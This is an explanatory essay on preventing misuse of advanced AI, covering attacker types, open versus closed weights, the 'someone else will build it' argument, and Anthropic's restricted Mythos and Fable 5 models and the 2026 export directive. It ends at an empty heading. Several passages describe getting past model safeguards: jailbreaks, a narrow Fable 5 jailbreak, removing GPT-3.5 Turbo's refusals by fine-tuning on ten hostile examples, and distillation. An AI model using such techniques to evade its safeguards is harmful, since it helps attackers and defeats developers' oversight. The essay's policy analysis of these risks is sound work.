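# Misuse of advanced AI: why it is hard to prevent, and whether restricting research only shifts who develops it

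## Who misuses AI and how capable models reach them

Misuse of artificial intelligence is harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with an AI system. Examples include cloning a daughter's voice to defraud her parents and using a model to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Researchers call damage that the user did not want a malfunction and treat it as a separate problem. Concern about misuse has grown with the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because one such model can write persuasive text, find flaws in software and answer expert questions in biology for anyone who uses it. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about what to do. Some want developers to hold back the most dangerous models, or to stop the research that leads to them. Others argue that a rival will soon supply the same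 abilities, so restraint only changes who builds them and when.

The modern discussion goes back to a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and the report it produced a year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed how AI could be used maliciously, and set out to do so for technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, and so open them to more people, and to make possible some attacks that no human could carry out unaided. They also expected attacks to become better targeted and harder to trace. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a fraudulent message to one victim. Tailoring takes skilled labour, so criminals had to choose between sending a few good messages and a great many crude ones.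 With a model doing the research and writing, they could send many more tailored messages.

Brundage and colleagues also saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real recordings, and this has largely happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

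### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what they know, what they can spend and what they want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang also read the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little agreement about whom they were guarding against. Magic, which builds coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft referred to low-skilled and medium-skilled actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. For the dispute over restriction, it is mostly enough to divide attackers into lone individuals, criminal groups, terrorist groups, and states with their armed forces.

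Lone individuals usually have little money and modest skill, and their motives are personal, such as a grudge, a fixation or quick cash. AI lets them do things they lack the expertise to do themselves. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to turn photographs of classmates into pornography. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

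Criminal groups want money, and the larger ones have enough of it to buy tools and hire specialists. In documented frauds, executives have authorised transfers of millions to impostors. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware, so a lone individual can buy what a gang has built. Criminals weigh cost against return, so making a crime more expensive may be enough to turn them to something else.

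That reasoning works less well on terrorist groups, which seek fear or mass death and do not need an attack to pay for itself. Their skills and budgets vary widely, and they have adapted ordinary commercial goods before. Brundage and colleagues noted that the Islamic State used cheap hobby drones loaded with explosives to attack from the air. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and the risk teams at government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Diplomats have tended to picture the danger as such groups acquiring autonomous weapons. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls that picture somewhat simplified, because a group needs different hardware, data, skills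 and money to arm a drone than to exploit a language model.

States have money, specialists and patience, and a few can build their own capable models. They spy, sabotage, spread propaganda and fight wars. AI companies have reported that state-linked groups used commercial models to study newly disclosed software flaws, evade detection and write code for hacking tools. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development among the misuses of civilian AI that affect international peace.

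Countries can disagree about whether a military use of AI is misuse or defence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions an allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it. Meta could fairly call that misuse, while the engineers involved would presumably call it national defence. Brundage and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every practice intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society, and by judging harm "from the victim's point of view". The same convention applies below, so harm that armed forces deliberately inflict with AI counts as misuse whichever army inflicts it. Calling it misuse implies no judgement about whether the war is just. An army that uses a model to repair its own software is not misusing it. The convention includes acts that many readers would defend,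 but the alternative is to decide which governments are in the right before asking whether anything could stop them.

Because the four groups differ so much, no single measure stops them all. A model's refusals may hinder a teenager with a grudge, but a government that trains its own models never encounters them. Guarding a company's servers is important against a foreign intelligence service but does nothing against someone who pays for a subscription. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorts potential thieves of AI models into five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. A tier near the bottom covers a single professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Google DeepMind, in a passage of its safety framework that Zhang quotes, judged that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons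 are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing it. Similarly, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can catch a small group that has to buy from a supplier, but a state with its own laboratories may never place an order.

### What developers publish and what they keep

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Copying the file costs very little by comparison. Anyone who has it can run the model, so most arguments about access ultimately concern who has the weights.

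The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights, and customers use the model through a service. Some services offer only an app. Others let customers connect their own software or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. In each case, the developer can monitor use, correct a fault for everyone at once and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People with enough computing power can then run the model privately, alter it and pass it on. Many people call these models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are, because most of the developers withhold the data and code used to train them.

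Publishing a model lets outside researchers test it for flaws, speakers of minority languages adapt it, and organisations with sensitive records use it without sending those records to another company. However, nobody can undo publication. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which puts off casual users, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already saved.

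Developers use safeguards to stop a model from helping with harm. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, run filters over questions and answers, watch accounts for suspicious use and ban offenders. Filters, monitoring and bans depend on the developer controlling the service, and someone who has the model's weights can often train it to stop refusing.

Even a developer with full control faces the problem of dual use, which is that the same ability serves legitimate and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues called AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, and doubted that researchers could simply avoid work that others might turn to harm. The standard example is finding flaws in software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to improve software security in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. A program's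 owner can use such a list to make repairs, but an attacker can use it to break in. A developer that made its model refuse all such work would hamper defenders as well as attackers.

### Five routes to a capable model

An ability that first appears in one company's laboratory can reach an attacker in five ways.

- Ordinary customer access: the attacker opens an account and uses the developer's own service. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a break-in, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions.
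- Published weights: the attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it out of the developer's sight.
- Distillation: someone trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, so that part of the stronger model's ability passes across without any theft of weights.
- Theft: an intruder or a disloyal employee copies the weights of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, although they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.
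- Independent rediscovery: another team reaches the same ability through its own research. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, though reproducing a large model also takes a great deal of computing power.

These routes are connected. Few criminals could afford to develop the abilities of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, by themselves. But a company or government that develops them may publish the model's weights, which criminals can then download. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread this way among malicious non-state groups, and why policy has not yet kept pace. The dispute therefore keeps returning to the capability lag, the time between one model reaching a level of ability and another,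 usually an open-weight one, matching it.

A single developer can close only some of the routes on this list. Withholding a model entirely rules out customer access and publication, and it also prevents distillation, which requires the model's outputs. The developer can make theft harder by spending on security. It has almost no control over whether a competitor rediscovers the same capabilities, and the case against restriction relies mainly on this last route.

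### The dispute over holding back

People often shorten the replaceability argument to "someone else will build it anyway," but it contains three claims: that others will develop the capability, that they will do so soon, and that holding back therefore achieves nothing.

Competitors will probably match a given model eventually, since they have often done so before. How soon they will match it has to be measured, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology. But concluding that restraint achieves nothing requires two further assumptions. The first is that the competitor will offer the ability to the same people on the same terms. If it keeps its model closed behind good safeguards, a lone individual who would have downloaded the original gains nothing from it. The second is that nobody can do anything useful in the meantime. If software companies use a head start of a few months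 to repair flaws, attackers who get the ability later will find fewer of them.

Opponents of restriction make a strong argument that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. Where a comparable model is already free to download, another may add little risk, and withholding it deprives researchers and defenders of it for a small gain in safety. Bengio and colleagues consider marginal risk a reasonable test but warn that several releases that each add a little risk can add a lot in total. The test also requires knowing the uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it, and the two sides have little to disagree about if the uplift is slight.

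Four views compete over what to do:

- Restrict access to dangerous models, for instance through staged access, which gives a model first to vetted users and to others later or never, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.
- Do not restrict, because others will supply the same capability.
- Stop the research by agreement, so that no rival is left to supply it.
- Use whatever delay is available as a preparation window, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers cannot yet use freely.

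Part of this disagreement appeared in two open letters in the summer of 2026. One was about the importance of open-weight models, and the other called for control over the pace of AI development. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered both letters. Some of the four views are compatible. Someone who thinks that every capability will eventually spread can still want to restrict it for a few months, provided that defenders use that time.

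## The case for restricting access to dangerous models

Supporters of restriction first argue that releasing a model is irreversible. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", and that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use. Özcan and colleagues, who value open models for the research they make possible, also note that users can get round a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request so that the model gives help it should refuse.

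Publishing a model is irreversible, which matters because developers make mistakes. If a company publishes a dangerous model, it has no remedy, even if someone discovers the danger the next day. Withholding a harmless model for a month only delays its users' access by a month. Supporters of restriction would therefore rather wait when testers are unsure what a model can do. This argument is much weaker for hosted services, because the developer keeps control of the model and can still respond to some problems discovered after release.

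A single attacker may also be enough to cause serious harm. An intruder needs to find only one serious hole in a piece of software, so the security team has to close them all. Amodei worries most about this imbalance in biology. He fears that capable models could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, releasing a model could be dangerous even though nearly everyone who downloads it is harmless. The argument is weaker for fraud, where one more criminal adds little to the total. Amodei treats the imbalance in biology as a worry that tests before release should confirm or dispel.

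Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. These measures would not ban open-weight models. He calls the harmless ones a public good and denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from them as anyone.

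### Borrowing from arms control

A fuller plan comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who model it on efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. They rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers, and reserve nonproliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors, whose capabilities, they argue, "all nations have an interest in limiting". They propose three measures:

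- Compute security: governments know where high-end AI chips are and stop smugglers from diverting them, much as they control fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They can monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips that report their location.
- Information security: states make sure that developers protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- AI security: companies detect and block malicious use of their services, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

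The plan covers several of the ways an attacker could get a dangerous capability. Chip controls hinder groups that want to train their own model, protecting the weights hinders theft, and screening hinders customers who want to misuse the model. But a developer that publishes its weights undoes much of this, because anyone can then download the model and run it without the company's screening. Chip controls still help only a little, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

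The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Enriched uranium is scarce, and a state that gives some away has less of it, whereas a person can share a model and keep a perfect copy. Inspectors who find missing uranium can try to get it back, but if they find one copy of a model, they still don't know how many others exist. If anything, this strengthens the case for acting before publication, because so little can be done afterwards.

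### The unilateralist's curse

If a careful developer holds a model back, a less careful one may still release something similar. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) why this can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that would affect everybody. Each wants what is best for all and makes an imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. As the group grows, so does the chance that its most optimistic member is badly wrong.

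The arithmetic is simple. Let each of *n* developers release a dangerous model with probability *p*, and let each decide independently. The chance that a given developer holds back is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one release is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

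Supporters of binding rules can cite this formula. If a law cut each of the ten developers' chance of release from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one release would fall from 65% to just under 10%. If instead one developer promised never to release and the other nine carried on as before, the chance would fall only to about 61%. The formula therefore also supports the replaceability argument, by making one company's restraint look almost futile.

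How much a developer reduces risk by restricting access to a dangerous model depends on how many others have the same capability. If only one company has it, that company can remove the whole risk of a release by withholding the model, until a competitor catches up. Its restraint matters less with each competitor that does. A leading developer therefore has the most influence early on, and can use that period to press for rules that will bind the others later.

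The formula also assumes that developers decide independently, but real developers watch each other. If all ten relied on the same test results and always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be 10%. Rivalry makes releases more likely, because one company's release gives the next an excuse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement, even when they feel sure of their own. For AI developers, that would mean sharing test results and perhaps accepting a common decision. Letting any company veto a release would go too far, because the most pessimistic company would then decide for everyone.

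### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model linked several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

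After finding a flaw, an attacker must write code that exploits it, and Mythos Preview had improved most at this step. Anthropic's testers had asked its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws in the browser's next version.

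Anthropic said it held the model back mainly because its safeguards were not yet good enough to block the most dangerous outputs, and it wanted to refine new ones on a less risky model first. It also expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted defenders to start repairs before then. Opponents of restriction argue that there is no point in waiting because competitors will catch up. Anthropic accepted much of what they say about competitors but concluded that defenders should hurry.

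Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All were to use the model for defence, such as searching their own code for flaws and staging trial attacks on their own systems. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

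Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to organisations that look after open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers often cannot pay for security work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), the project had roughly 50 initial partners and was adding about 150 more.

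One private company had therefore decided whose software got protection first, and it chose mostly large American firms. The choice was sensible in that a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than a flaw in a small firm's accounting program. But a hospital or small supplier with its own software had to wait. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to run such work.

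### Mythos 5 for a few and Fable 5 for everyone

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, noted how quickly the company had gone from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

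Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation for dangerous requests or answers. When a classifier intervened, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity and other areas, and deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

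Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a closed developer can split access this way. Programmers could use most of the model's abilities while a vetted group used the rest. In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. Its most capable Mythos models remained limited. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, access to the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, stayed with a small set of vetted organisations.

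### Was it partly publicity?

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) that he thought the caution was justified in this case, though he called claims that a model is too dangerous to release "a great way to build buzz around a new model". Some observers suspected such a sales technique, because a company that makes this claim is also telling customers and investors how powerful its product is. Willison checked part of the evidence himself, and found the OpenBSD repair in the project's public records, dated 25 March, among code about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who were receiving large numbers of AI-written reports about security flaws, many of them good.

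A harsher version of the charge is that companies such as Anthropic exaggerate danger to obtain rules that suit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. In response, Amodei agreed that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said he opposed one.

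Anthropic could easily have had both motives. It gained attention from the announcement, but it also gave up general sales of its best model for two months and paid for other companies to use it. The repaired flaws were real whatever its motives. Its financial interest is a better reason to distrust its judgement about which rules it should face, and is also a reason to have someone else do the testing.

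### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Government officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who described a way of prompting Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify several software flaws and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

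Anthropic complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It later tested whether eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could produce the report's single attack demonstration, and all eight could. Opponents of restriction use the same kind of marginal-risk argument to defend open-weight models. The argument seems good here, if the tests were fair, because Commerce had withdrawn a model over an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

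Officials had chosen an unusual legal tool. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it cited two provisions as authority. Mayer Brown (2026), in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, identifies them as follows:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
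- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, found a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. But it knew of no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. The Commerce Department also had not previously treated remote access to software as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that providing such access was not an export as long as they transferred no technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

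Whether access to a model counts as an export depends on what the customer receives. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this rule fits a chatbot badly because a customer gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a customer who asks enough questions can use the answers for distillation and so extract part of the model. But the essay points out that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the directive down.

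On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to let government evaluators test important models before release and to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted more innocent programming work.

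The episode offers some support for restriction. Anthropic could withdraw a closed model everywhere within hours and repair it for every customer in under three weeks. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the version the Amazon researchers had jailbroken. But the directive also left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Officials had not published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they would act. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process, but that this order did not meet those conditions.

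Others thought Anthropic had brought the restrictions on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a government will eventually believe a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extreme about national security. DW reported, however, that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and that OpenAI had agreed.

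### Where export law stops

Export controls require someone to ask permission before a controlled item changes hands. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the danger from open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

Chips are the clearest of these points, since only a few companies make them and officials can count and trace them. In November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) tightened the rules on them. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Department of Commerce, now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, although it exempts many American-owned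 buyers. It also restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. These rules may slow a foreign developer training a dangerous model, but they cannot affect a model it has already released.

The law can probably cover unpublished weights too. A company that sends weights abroad is handing over the technology itself, which is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a customer's question. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, announced its repeal that May and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

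Once a model's weights are published, the law can do very little to restrict access to them. American export rules generally exempt material that is already available to the public, and enforcement would be difficult even without that exemption. When a model is hosted, as Tech Policy Press observed, the weights stay on American servers and only access crosses the border, so officials can give orders to the company that runs the service. Once people can download the model, no single company controls access to it. Anyone with a copy can make another, and officials would have to find and stop each person who did.

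The directive also did not apply to developers in other countries. The day after Anthropic shut down its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. According to Lawfare, Z.ai advertised the model with a promise of access without borders.

A government that wanted to control open-weight models through licences would therefore have to act before the weights were published, and in the United States it might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

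## The argument that restriction only changes who develops AI, and when

Opponents of restriction generalise from cases like GLM-5.2, which anyone could download while Anthropic's strongest models were switched off. They argue that if a careful developer holds back, a less careful one will supply the same capability a little later, so the harm will happen anyway. Defenders of open models conclude from this replaceability argument that developers may as well publish, while some laboratories and governments conclude that careful developers should build the most capable models first and keep control of them.

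### The premises

The full argument needs five premises:

1. Another developer is able to build the capability.
2. That developer will build it even if the first one holds back.
3. It will do so soon.
4. It will offer the capability to at least as many dangerous people, with safeguards that are no better.
5. Holding back costs something, such as benefits to ordinary users or influence over how the technology develops.

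There is good evidence that rivals are often able to develop advanced AI themselves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the leading closed ones at a fraction of the cost. Gomes notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that DeepSeek did this despite severe American restrictions on the chips it could buy.

It is harder to show that a rival would have gone ahead regardless. A follower learns from the leader that something can be done, reads whatever the leader publishes and may train its own models on the leader's outputs. If the leader had stopped, the follower would probably have taken longer. People usually support the argument with dates on which rivals caught up, but in most of those cases the leader had kept going.

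The argument depends on a premise that is easy to overlook, which is that restraint has drawbacks. Without it, the argument shows at most that restraint is useless, which is no reason to object when a company holds back. To show that restraint is a mistake, an opponent has to identify its drawbacks and weigh them against whatever the delay achieves.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A developer is thinking of holding a model back for six months, after which a rival will offer something equivalent. While the model is unavailable, attackers do 10 units less harm each month than they would have done with it, so the delay avoids 60 units. Ordinary users lose 7 units of benefit a month, or 42 in total. Some of them also move to a less careful supplier and stay there, which adds 1 unit of harm a month for 24 months, or 24 in total. The net result is:

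60 − 42 − 24 = −6

Based on these figures, the developer should release the model, but small changes to them reverse that conclusion. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Quantity | In the example | Break-even value | If it were instead | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided per month | 10 | 11 | 12 | +6 |
| Benefit forgone per month | 7 | 6 | 5 | +6 |
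| Months of holding back | 6 | 8 | 10 | +6 |
| Extra harm per month from switching | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | +6 |
| Months the extra harm lasts | 24 | 18 | 12 | +6 |

If the developer has underestimated the harm by a tenth, the case for release disappears. Nobody can estimate harm from misuse that precisely, so a calculation this close should not persuade anyone. But if attackers could do 100 units of harm a month, as they might with a model that helped them start a pandemic, holding it back would clearly be better, doing 534 units more good than harm. If the model were worth more to its users each month than to attackers, a delay of any length would do more harm than good.

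A faster rival strengthens the case for release. If it arrives after two months, the result falls to −18, because the delay avoids less harm and the users who switched to the rival still don't return. If the rival's safeguards are as good as the first developer's, switching adds no harm and the result rises to +18. In that case the delay alone is worth 18 units, though opponents of restriction often treat "only a delay" as "no effect".

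The delay avoids 60 units only if something ends the harm on a fixed date, such as the release of better security software next year. If defenders instead start work only when the model comes out, and then need a year to catch up, attackers get a year whenever the release happens, and the delay only changes when that year begins. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether defenders use it to prepare.

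### The case for publishing openly

A developer has little reason to publish a model just because a rival would soon release an equivalent one. If the rival's release is a month away, publishing today adds only a month of harm, but also only a month of benefit. Defenders of open models therefore need to show that openness is valuable in itself, and they offer many arguments that it is.

Their best-known recent statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The State of AI counted 25 companies as initial signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that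 defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The signatories make the replaceability argument near the end of the letter, where they warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips and data-centre services needed to run them. But supporting open weights evidently does not require a company to oppose every restriction, since eight of the eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing signed the letter.

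Their most serious point is the danger of concentrated power. A company or government that alone holds a powerful model can also misuse it, and outsiders may never find out. The French developer Mistral, which publishes weights, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. The export-control directive of June 2026 gave customers a reason to agree, because a business running a downloaded model would have kept access to it. Willison thought the letter's signatories had reason to worry about similar action against open models.

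Publishing weights spreads power only to a limited extent, though, because it does not spread the computers needed to run the models. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Someone with an ordinary server can run a small model, while the owner of a large data centre can run thousands of copies of a big one. Publication breaks a company's monopoly over a model, but the owners of the data centres keep most of their advantage.

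Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that many countries cannot train their own models and rely on open ones. If rich countries restrict open models without offering an alternative, he says, people will turn to smuggled chips, offshore suppliers and unsupervised software. He also argues that restriction does not address the real weakness, which is that anyone able to fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards. In an experiment he cites, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model.

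He is right that keeping weights secret does not solve the fine-tuning problem. But a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the examples a customer sends, test the altered model and withdraw the service, none of which is possible for a copy on someone's own machine. Restriction therefore addresses part of the weakness, probably the part that is hardest to address later.

The evidence that restriction displaces misuse is also indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show people evading rules about AI, but neither shows how many attackers would find a substitute for an unpublished model, because the network smuggled hardware and the survey covered workplace use.

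Gomes thinks publication should come with controls. He wants computer chips that record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and report regularly to a licensing authority. These are also restrictions, but on hardware rather than research. They would do little about small models that people can already run on a laptop, and he accepts that older chips without these features would remain in use for years.

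### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

The signatories of the open-weights letter rely on the history of open-source software, where publishing code let many people find and fix its flaws. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had questioned that comparison six years earlier, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They pointed out that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, and argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

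Whether publication helps attackers depends partly on what they would have learned without it, through their own work or from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this question of replaceability as only one consideration. Another is whether attackers have the skill to use what they read. Publication helps defenders if it draws more people into looking for a solution, a good solution exists, and those who need it can adopt it cheaply.

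Software does well on these tests. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, its maker can usually write a fix and send it to millions of computers automatically. A method for cloning voices can't be countered with an update like this. A bank can change how it confirms a transfer, but families have to learn to distrust a familiar voice. In biology, a vaccine might work very well and still take too long to reach people.

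The risk of misuse also depends on what is published. A paper describing a new method mainly helps readers who can implement it, and few criminals can. Using a finished model takes much less skill. An argument for publishing a paper is therefore weaker when applied to publishing the model's weights, even when both come from the same research.

This also makes published weights different from open-source software. A volunteer who finds a mistake in published code can often fix it by changing a few lines, and everyone can adopt the fix. Outsiders can also study published weights and discover that a model gives dangerous advice, which is valuable. But if the developer then releases a safer version, an attacker will keep the old one because it is dangerous.

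### The case for careful developers leading

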